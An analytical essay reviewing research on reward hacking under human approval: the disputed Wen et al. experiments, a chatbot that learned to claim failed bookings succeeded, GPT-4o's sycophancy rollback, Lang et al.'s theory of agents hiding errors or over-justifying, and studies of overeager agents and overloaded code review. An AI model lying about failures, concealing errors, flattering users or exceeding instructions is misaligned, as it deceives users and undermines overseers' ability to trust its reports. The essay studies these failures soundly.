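Chandna and colleagues say Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story. They seem to be right about the cuts. But a table in the paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. Readers could easily have missed this, because the paper doesn't discuss it and the table also leaves the story out of the answering model's inputs, although that model did receive the opening.

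### What the rerun isolates

Using the original set-up, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the pattern that Wen and colleagues had reported for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped.

They then gave both the answering model and the reward model the full story. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can process 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Some early answers reached the length limit before giving a verdict, which may be why the curve starts below chance.)

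To see how much the full story had contributed, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| | Story cut short, and hidden from the reward model | Full story for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Accuracy slips from about 52% to about 50% | No run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

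The two runs with Llama 3.1 show that the full story made a large difference to accuracy. They don't show whether the model needed it more than the reward model did, because Chandna and colleagues restored or removed it for both at once.

The rerun shows less clearly what caused the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as rising reward with falling accuracy. Llama 3.1 didn't reward hack even when the story was cut, so the missing text can't have been enough to cause it, though their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers didn't test these separately. They argue that the result is fragile if either a different model or slightly more realistic prompts can remove it.

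The new prompts were a bigger change than that suggests. They told the model that an external checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and that unverified quotations would lose points. This directly discouraged inventing quotations, which was one of the main ways Wen and colleagues' trained models had persuaded raters.

It's also doubtful that Llama 3.1 stopped reward hacking when the story was cut. Accuracy on two-option questions can't fall far if it starts near 50%, since a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time. Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that rises while correctness doesn't. This run may fit that description, because accuracy stayed near chance and Chandna and colleagues indicate that the reward rose. They didn't show any outputs to people, so it's unknown whether raters would have found the arguments more convincing.

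Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the budget didn't cover further combinations. The authors also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model.

A more useful test for agents would give the full story to the answering model and only the argument to the reward model, because an agent may have read a whole repository while the rater reads only its closing message. In the original experiment neither model had the information, and in the corrected one both did, so neither experiment resembles this case.

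### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used. They agree that leading companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say many other companies may not. But a developer with limited computing power could still choose shorter stories or drop the questions the model can't answer.

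The authors say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long article. This is a reasonable aim, since their own raters had three minutes for passages that take about fifteen minutes to read. But those raters could still look for a quotation in the passage. The human judgments used to train this reward model came from earlier debate experiments, in which judges couldn't read the whole story but had no time limit and could see which quotations a tool had verified. The reward model had neither the passage nor the tool, so it was less able to check an answer than either group.

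The two sides also disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was unintended. Wen and colleagues point out that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, and that their human raters differed enough from the reward models for the effect on people to count as unintended. They describe the work as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a fault so that they can study the fault. Chandna and colleagues think the set-up was so unrealistic that the result belongs with cases where researchers deliberately induced such behaviour.

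There's no reason to doubt that the behaviour was "unintended" in the sense that nobody wanted the model to mislead people. If the cuts were bugs, as Chandna and colleagues believe, the result was even less intended. But the original paper also said that the behaviour emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", and the question-answering results don't support this claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the reply, which presents the flaws in the reward models as part of the design.

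The criticism doesn't change the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. A model that usually can't find the right answer can therefore learn to sound right to people if its reward comes from a judge that can't check its answers. This could matter when an agent lacks access to a file it needs, or when a user asks for something impossible. The experiment is weak evidence about models that could have found the right answer.

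### The programming result

The criticism of the programming experiment is much weaker, because the reward came from running each program on two tests. The tests could detect some wrong programs, and a correct program would earn the full reward.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens. This cut off about 35% of them according to their summary, or roughly 30% according to their more detailed check. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, perhaps forty lines of Python, and some reference solutions were longer than that.

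Both limits could have made the code harder to read. A program that exceeds the length limit will probably fail its tests and earn no reward, so training may have favoured dense code that fits. A model that can't see the end of a problem may also add branches for cases that the missing text might mention.

This might explain part of the loss of readability, but not why wrong programs passed more of the raters' tests. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests explains that more directly.

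In Wen and colleagues' control experiment with the full test suite, the false positive rate rose much less, which also suggests that the token limits weren't the main cause. If this run used the same limits, which seems likely, the limits alone can't have caused the larger rise under the two-test reward. The limits might still have made it worse, since a reward based on two easy tests gives a model less incentive to use its forty lines on difficult cases.

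Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect in programming. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning or ask anyone to judge programs. The result therefore still stands, with its existing weaknesses, although the false positive rate might have risen less without the limit on program length.

### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has led models to mislead people in real products, but they note that this feedback came from users, which they consider importantly different from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF.

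Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's requests. The company can instruct them, test them and drop those who do careless work, but annotators often don't know exactly what the user wanted and rarely find out whether the answer worked.

Users know what they wanted and may find out later that the work was wrong, but they usually press thumbs-up or thumbs-down before then. Nobody trains them to rate answers, and the company can't easily tell whether someone approved an answer because it was right or because it was flattering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that developers might still train on these ratings because they are free, allow continuous training, and may help a company please its users and adapt answers to each of them.

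The data also differ in form, because a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, not a comparison. Williams and colleagues therefore used KTO, an algorithm that can learn from separate positive and negative labels.

The distinction between users and annotators isn't always sharp. Users make the comparisons that count as votes on Chatbot Arena, and Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on those votes. Both users and annotators are unable to judge actions they don't see.

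### A booking that never happened

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already gone through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by another language model. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

In one of their four settings, a simulated user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the chatbot mentions the error, the user tends to give negative feedback.

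The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more information. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training across the four settings.

The user in the booking setting is in a similar position to someone who rates a coding agent by its closing message. Even a careful user couldn't tell from the conversation that the booking had failed. Williams and colleagues also looked at models' reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. They found some signs of strategic manipulation, but more often the reasoning had become distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. A rater who could read the reasoning might therefore find a plausible excuse rather than a plan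 to deceive.

In another setting, users asked a therapy-style chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made only some users willing to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people. But a developer who checked a random sample of conversations might miss the behaviour.

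Like the question-answering experiment, the booking experiment is limited because the model couldn't succeed honestly. The tool failed, so an honest report usually earned a poor rating. A real agent's tools work most of the time, so training would also reward honest reports of success. The model would still have an incentive to lie when a tool failed, but it's unclear whether it would learn to do that or to report what happened whether or not the tool worked. The experiment also had no real users, so it can't show how often people would punish an honest report of failure.

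### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because the model had become excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check.

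In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is evidence from a real product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment of how several changes had combined. The ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. OpenAI also didn't report an increase in wrong answers that people approved, and flattery can win approval without any false claim about finished work.

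OpenAI's testing of updates made this type of failure harder to notice. Before a full release, it showed a promising model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. If people like flattery, a flattering model will also do well in this test. Expert testers can provide a separate check, but Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI overrode their concerns about the model's behaviour.

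### Rating after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give more accurate feedback once they know the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of product features, while the shopper had to ask about them. The table sometimes left a feature unspecified, but otherwise the chatbot had the information it needed to answer truthfully.

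A language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings used in training. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the purchase met their needs.

The researchers measured the real value of each decision separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scored 1.

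Suppose a television's chance of having the required 8K resolution is 30%, and it would be the cheapest suitable option if it did. The expected value of buying it is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

If the chatbot's claims raise the shopper's confidence to 90%, the shopper expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The television hasn't changed, but an immediate rating will probably be higher. A rating based on the outcome doesn't reward the false claim, because the simulated outcome depends on the television, not on what the chatbot said about it.

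As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value of shoppers' decisions fell. Liang, Hu and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with versions of Llama 3 8B trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
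| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer comparing only their immediate ratings would have missed that one chatbot led people to much worse decisions.

An experiment with shopping chatbots partly addresses the main objection to Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, because the chatbot usually had the facts and still learned to mislead shoppers who couldn't check them. When none of the products had 8K resolution, for example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. But a language model gave the training ratings, and the human study compared two trained chatbots without including the model they started from. The human study shows that people were worse off with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings than with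 the other one, but the evidence that shoppers' decisions got worse during training comes from simulated shoppers.

The method is harder to apply to code. For a television, the simulation only has to determine whether it has the feature the shopper asked for. To simulate what happens after a developer accepts a patch, it would have to find where the code fails, which is the check that raters don't have time to do. A company could instead ask developers again after they had used the code for a month, but it would get fewer ratings and have to wait for them.

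## Why rewarding approval favours extensive work

Liang, Hu and colleagues could separate shoppers' satisfaction from the real value of their purchases because they knew which televisions had 8K resolution. A developer who trains an agent on approval usually sees only the approval rate, which combines two quantities:

approval = correctness × acceptance rate + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate

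The acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. Approval rises when the agent gets more tasks right, but also when raters accept more of its wrong work.

### What each kind of gain is worth

Suppose an agent gets 40% of its tasks right, and raters approve 80% of its right work and 30% of its wrong work. Approval is then

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50

If the false positive rate rises to 48%, about the increase that Wen and colleagues measured for programs, approval becomes

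0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.48 ≈ 0.61

To reach 61% through better work alone, the agent would have to raise its correctness from 40% to about 62%.

Turning one wrong output into a right one raises its chance of approval from the false positive rate to the acceptance rate. One more percentage point of correctness is therefore worth the difference between the two rates, while one more point on the false positive rate is worth the share of outputs that are wrong. With acceptance at 80%, this gives:

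| Correctness | False positive rate | Approval gained from one more point of correctness | Approval gained from one more point of false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 48% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An agent that has become good at getting wrong work accepted gains less reward from improving its correctness, because raters already approve much of its wrong work. Convincing raters to accept wrong work adds the most reward on tasks the agent usually fails, because it produces little wrong work on easy ones.

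Better presentation can raise approval rates for both correct and incorrect work. If a clear report makes raters ten percentage points more likely to approve any output, overall approval rises by ten points however often the agent is correct. Some of that gain is deserved, because raters were wrongly rejecting a fifth of the correct work.

These figures show what each gain would be worth, not how easily a model could achieve it. If an agent can learn to solve more tasks, training on approval will still reward it for doing so. But RLHF usually rewards an output for beating other attempts at the same task, so correct attempts have an advantage only when there are some. If every attempt is wrong, the reward depends entirely on other differences that the rater notices.

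The formula doesn't specify what makes raters accept more. Agents might achieve this by hiding mistakes or by showing a lot of work. A theory of raters who see only part of what an agent did covers both possibilities.

### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an agent that takes its environment through a sequence of states. Each state has some value to the rater, and the sum of these values is the sequence's true return, G. The agent sees every state, but the rater sees only an observation of each, such as a line in a log, and different sequences can produce identical logs.

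The rater therefore has to guess what happened. For each sequence that could have produced the log, the rater has some degree of belief that it did. The apparent return is the average of the true returns, weighted by these beliefs:

G_obs = sum of (belief in a sequence × its true return)

The rater chooses between two logs according to the formula that reward models usually assume, with G_obs as the score. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers G_obs, apart from a constant, and trains the agent to maximise the average of G_obs when it should maximise the average of G.

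Unlike a real rater, this imaginary one has fixed values, weighs every possibility and never gets tired, though its choices are still somewhat random. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Any failure in the model comes from missing information, not from haste or lack of skill.

### Hiding a failed installation

In one of their examples, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if it tries to install CUDA and fails.

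The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs any errors, or use a command that discards error messages. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses 1 more point than a visible one. The installation works half the time.

Suppose the log reports that the drivers were installed and then stops. The rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, for a return of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The apparent return is the average, −2. If the log shows a failure, the return is 1 − 5 = −4, which looks worse to the rater than a log that stops after the installation.

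| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and discards errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is best for the rater, but training favours discarding them. A little suspicion from the rater doesn't change this, because output that shows no errors looks better than a visible failure until the rater is more than 83% sure that a failure is hidden.

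Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows it, compared with some reference agent, if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher, whether or not it intends to deceive. A run's overestimation is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Here the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, for an average of 1.5.

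### Working to prove that nothing is hidden

A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA now installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But stopping leaves a silent log, with an apparent return of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4

Trying to install CUDA with errors logged has a true and apparent return of

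0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5

Discarding errors looks slightly worse, at about −2.9. Training therefore favours an attempt that will almost certainly fail with its errors visible, because this shows that the agent isn't hiding a failed attempt. Showing this leaves the rater 3.5 points worse off.

Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, after a finding in psychology that people can come to depend on external rewards for work. A run's underestimation is the amount by which its true return exceeds the return apparent to the rater. An agent shows overjustification, compared with a reference agent, if its average underestimation is lower but its true return is lower too.

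Their everyday example is a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would tell the advisor more about it but leave no time to plan.

In another example, an agent that has installed Python chooses whether to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and how much to log. A successful installation is worth 5 points more than stopping after Python, and a failed one is worth 1 point less. By default the log shows only errors, so success leaves no message. A "verbose" option also records success, but using it subtracts 1 point because the rater dislikes the long log. The installation works half the time, but a rater who sees no message thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed.

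| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Rewarding approval favours the long log even though the rater dislikes it, because a quiet installation gets almost no credit if it succeeds and the full penalty if it fails.

Trusting silence doesn't solve the problem. If the rater gives a 90% chance that silence means success, stopping after Python appears to be worth 4.5 points, more than either way of installing NumPy, so the agent gets credit for skipping the work. Training favours the long log when the rater's belief is below 30% and stopping when it is above. It never favours the quiet installation, because stopping leaves the same silence without the risk of an error message.

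Lang and colleagues also trained simple agents on choices made by a simulated rater. The agents' behaviour switched where the CUDA calculation predicted, and in the NumPy example it matched the predictions in all but four settings. These simulations check the mathematics but involved no people or language models.

### Why one of the two must occur

The main theorem compares the agent with the highest possible true return to the agent with the highest possible apparent return. It assumes that what happened completely determines the log, and that neither agent is best on both measures. Under these assumptions, the agent with the highest apparent return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the other agent.

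This follows from a short calculation. For any agent,

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

with every term an average over the agent's runs. The agent that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the agent that is best, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. Higher overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

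Overjustification, the formal counterpart of work done for show, occurs when an agent gives up something the rater values, such as time, low computing costs or a readable log, to produce evidence that its work is good. The evidence can be completely accurate.

Extensive-looking work can be deceptive inflation or overjustification. In the invented free-delivery example, the agent that changed "more than 50" to "more than 49" added tests and documentation that made a wrong fix look right, which is deceptive inflation. Adding the same material to a correct fix would be overjustification if maintaining it cost the shop more than it was worth, and neither failure if the tests were worth having. A rater who hasn't checked the code may not be able to tell these cases apart.

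The theorem doesn't predict how large the loss is or which failure occurs. It describes the best possible agents after unlimited comparisons, and real training stops well short of that. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that tell the rater directly what they did. An agent's closing message could be treated as part of the log, but then the rater's belief would have to include how much to trust it, and the examples don't cover this.

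In principle, a developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had led to a poor choice of behaviour, and the correction led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater minds the difference. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of theory, but nobody can yet write down a real rater's beliefs about a long agent run.

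### The argument for rewarded extent

The theory shows that raters who see only part of the work can end up rewarding extra visible work. Some tasks offer a quick check, such as an order page, and there an agent gains little by describing its work at length. Where raters can't check, training on approval will make real agents produce more extensive work only if three claims hold:

1. Raters give more credit for work they can see signs of.
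2. An agent can produce those signs more easily than it can produce correct work.
3. Raters' approval has enough influence on training to pass this preference on.

One objection to the claim about visible signs is that extensive work can be real evidence of care. An agent that writes and runs tests may find its own mistakes, so a rater who prefers patches with tests may be reasoning well. However, that preference may not stay reasonable once training rewards agents for satisfying it.

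Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 60 of them right, and attaches tests to 48 of the right patches and 16 of the wrong ones. A patch with tests is then right 75% of the time, and one without tests about 33% of the time. A hurried rater who approves every patch with tests and rejects the rest will approve 16 of the 40 wrong patches, a false positive rate of 40%. If training then leads the agent to attach tests to every patch without making more of them right, the same rater will approve all 100, including the 40 wrong ones.

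| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with tests | 64 | 100 |
| Share of these that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Approval | 64% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 100% |

The rater's rule of treating tests as a sign of good work was sensible before training but became useless afterwards. Raters who noticed this would stop being impressed by tests, but they might still be suspicious of the occasional patch without them. The agent would then have to keep adding tests to avoid looking careless, like the agent that prints a long log.

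This is the worst case. If writing tests makes the agent's patches correct more often, the extra work may be worthwhile. A developer can tell which case applies only by measuring correctness separately from approval.

Nobody has shown that raters of agent work give much credit for extent for its own sake. The people in the flowchart study who trusted a reasonable process may have been looking at a short one, and voters in Computer Agent Arena went mainly by perceived correctness, not length. The approval formula predicts this when people can recognise failure. If raters approve 90% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work, each percentage point of correctness adds 0.8 points of approval. But people can easily check whether a PDF file now asks for a password, so their votes on that are weak evidence of how they would vote on a 2,000-line patch.

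Extensive work takes the rater's time and is annoying to read, but in the NumPy example the long log still scores highest as long as the annoyance counts for less than 3 points, compared with 5 for the installation itself. If it counts for more than 3, the agent stops after Python, so the rater still doesn't get the quiet installation.

Extra work mainly annoys people who read it. A rater with two minutes will probably see a line saying that the agent changed 14 files and passed 40 tests, and move on. Reviewers who read every line and developers who maintain the code later are more affected. Annoyance is therefore most likely to lower approval when raters check carefully, and approval given straight after delivery leaves out most of the maintenance burden.

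Signs of quality are plausibly easier to produce than correct work, but this depends on the task. A language model can write documentation for a wrong program as fluently as for a right one. But fixing a simple bug takes no more effort than writing five tests around it. When a task is beyond the agent's ability, more effort can add signs of quality but can't produce a right answer.

The most serious objection is that approval may have limited influence, because developers now train many coding agents largely on automatic tests, which give no reward for a long report. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes repository tasks graded by tests as a major source of synthetic training data for coding and says that such tests are widely regarded as the most reliable reward.

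But the Qwen team also judges web pages partly on appearance and layout, which tests capture poorly, and trains on the reactions of real users. The team argues that users are the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted. Training on signals from their feedback improved results on five of the team's internal benchmarks, one of them by 13.3 points. The company measured these gains itself, but they suggest that user reactions carry a good deal of information about quality. The team's methods also show that approval still influences the training of at least one family of coding agents.

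Rewards based on tests could also produce extensive code, because a patch that handles cases nobody mentioned is more likely to pass a hidden test. A developer who sees an agent produce bloated patches therefore can't conclude that human raters caused this.

### What experiments on agents have measured

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, approval rose without correctness improving, but this doesn't show that approval rewards more extensive work, since the trained model's programs became less modular and harder to read. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on human approval and then measured whether its work became more extensive. The closest result, in *The Verification Horizon*, concerns automatic judges. For web page building tasks, the Qwen team compared judges that only read the source code with one that opens the page in a browser and uses it. The team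 reports that the judges that only read code are open to "length-exploitation hacking", in which, as the name suggests, an agent gains reward by writing longer code. The judge that uses the page resists this.

This supports part of the argument, because the judges couldn't see the result and rewarded length. A person who reads code without running it is in a similar position. But the judges were models, which don't get bored by long code, and a tired rater might well prefer the shorter version.

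*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents do more than the user asked, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings. It tests four products, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, on 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code's rate was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, and 17.1% when the same tasks omitted this. Across all the models the products shared, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points.

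Agents do exceed their instructions, but that is different from doing extra work to impress a rater. Deleting an old backup doesn't make the work look more thorough, and a user who noticed would presumably be annoyed. The benchmark also measures finished products, so it can't show which part of training caused the behaviour. One statement in the prompt stopped the behaviour on Claude Code, so the agent may have guessed wrongly about what it was allowed to do.

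The evidence that reward shapes behaviour is stronger when the behaviour is dishonesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in the same reinforcement learning run. The researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and led other copies to believe the reverse. They measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise.

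The early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. The late version's rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and the gap between its two conditions was much larger than the early version's 16 points. The same pattern appeared in a test of falsified logs. The model's honesty therefore depended more on its beliefs about the grader later in training. If the same holds for other behaviour, agents might write long reports for graders they expect to like long reports and short ones for graders they don't. This is a guess, because the researchers tested only honesty.

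*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Lang and colleagues' theory to language-model agents. The researchers trained small models to play roles, answer questions by searching, and shop online. A second model checked each full trajectory for deception, a third reviewed the cases it flagged, and each confirmed case reduced the agent's reward. This reduced deception more than the best competing method did, and the agents also completed more of the searching and shopping tasks without deception.

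Their method targets deceptive inflation and would not reduce overjustification. The agent that prints the long NumPy log hides nothing, so the monitor flags nothing and the agent keeps its reward. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of training produces an honest agent, but an honest agent can still waste effort proving its honesty.

To separate these possibilities, a developer could train copies of one agent on the same tasks with two groups of raters who see only the closing message. One group would be trusting, and the other would have learned to doubt any claim that comes without evidence. The theory predicts that agents trained with the trusting raters would skip work or conceal failures, while those trained with the doubtful raters would add tests, logs and explanations beyond what the task needs. If both sets of agents became equally extensive, the cause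 would have to be something else, perhaps a simple liking for length.

### More code than reviewers can read

Approval also matters outside training, because developers approve agents' code at work every day. If the amount of code grows faster than the time available to review it, these developers become like hurried raters.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

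The company reached its target. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early-2025 monthly figure of 21.2. Part of this rise reflects company-wide changes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for those changes, and estimate a gain of about 1.5 times.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
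|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the average pull request lengthened as much as the median one, lines per reviewer grew about 3.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew about ninefold.

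The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

The longer pull requests don't look like padding. The company's target counted pull requests, so a developer could have met it more easily by splitting work into small pieces, but not by making each piece longer. The added pull requests also contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. He et al. say their checks are evidence against manipulation of the target but don't show how valuable the added code was.

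Quality did not drop suddenly either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These rough measures would miss many defects, especially those that surface months later. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the results may not apply to other companies.

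Reviewers checked AI-written code no less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The decline in review affected all code and seems to have come from the total volume.

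*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a wider sample, covering 224 organisations that work on AI and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request.

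Neither study measured whether reviewers preferred longer changes, or whether any AI company trains on their decisions. But both show that an approval can provide little information. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received an approval without a written comment. An AI developer who used those approvals as a reward couldn't tell whether a reviewer had read the change and found nothing wrong or hadn't read it.

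## Helping people find errors

Reviewers with more code than they can read would catch more mistakes if something pointed them to the right lines. Researchers have tried models that write criticisms, tools that split a program into smaller pieces or pick revealing test inputs, training that makes answers easier to check, and better displays of what an agent did. Many of these aids save time, and people often like them, but there is less evidence that they make people's verdicts more accurate.

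### Written critiques

A written critique helps if confirming a mistake is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI with short summaries of long passages. People looked for flaws in each summary, with no time limit, either alone or with up to eight model-written criticisms that they could accept, edit or ignore.

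Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had planted and described. People found 27% of these flaws alone and 45% with the model's criticisms. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. Even with the criticisms, people missed more than half of the flaws.

The extra criticisms weren't noticeably worse. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

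People with help also judged ordinary model-written summaries more harshly. They found fault with 78% of them, up from 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew how many flaws these summaries had, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgment, more nitpicking or both.

CriticGPT extended the method to code. Training it required people to judge critiques, which raises the same problem as judging programs, because a critique can sound right but be wrong. Planted bugs helped here too, because contractors who had inserted a bug into ChatGPT's code already knew what a good critique should mention when they ranked several critiques of the altered program. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings and then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers without a known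 bug, they often disagreed about which was better.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's review as a draft to edit. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. On naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught, the assisted reviews covered the serious problems much more completely than reviews by contractors working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. But the assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints.

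False claims are hard to avoid because a critic model that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques per program and chose one by its reward model score plus a bonus for length. Changing the bonus let them trade missed bugs against invented ones, but they don't know which balance would help raters most.

CriticGPT found the flaw in the function that was supposed to open files only inside "/safedir". It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the request didn't mention writing. The researchers print several of CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program and note that at least one describes a bug that doesn't exist, but they don't identify it. A rater who doesn't know much about encryption would have trouble telling which comments are wrong.

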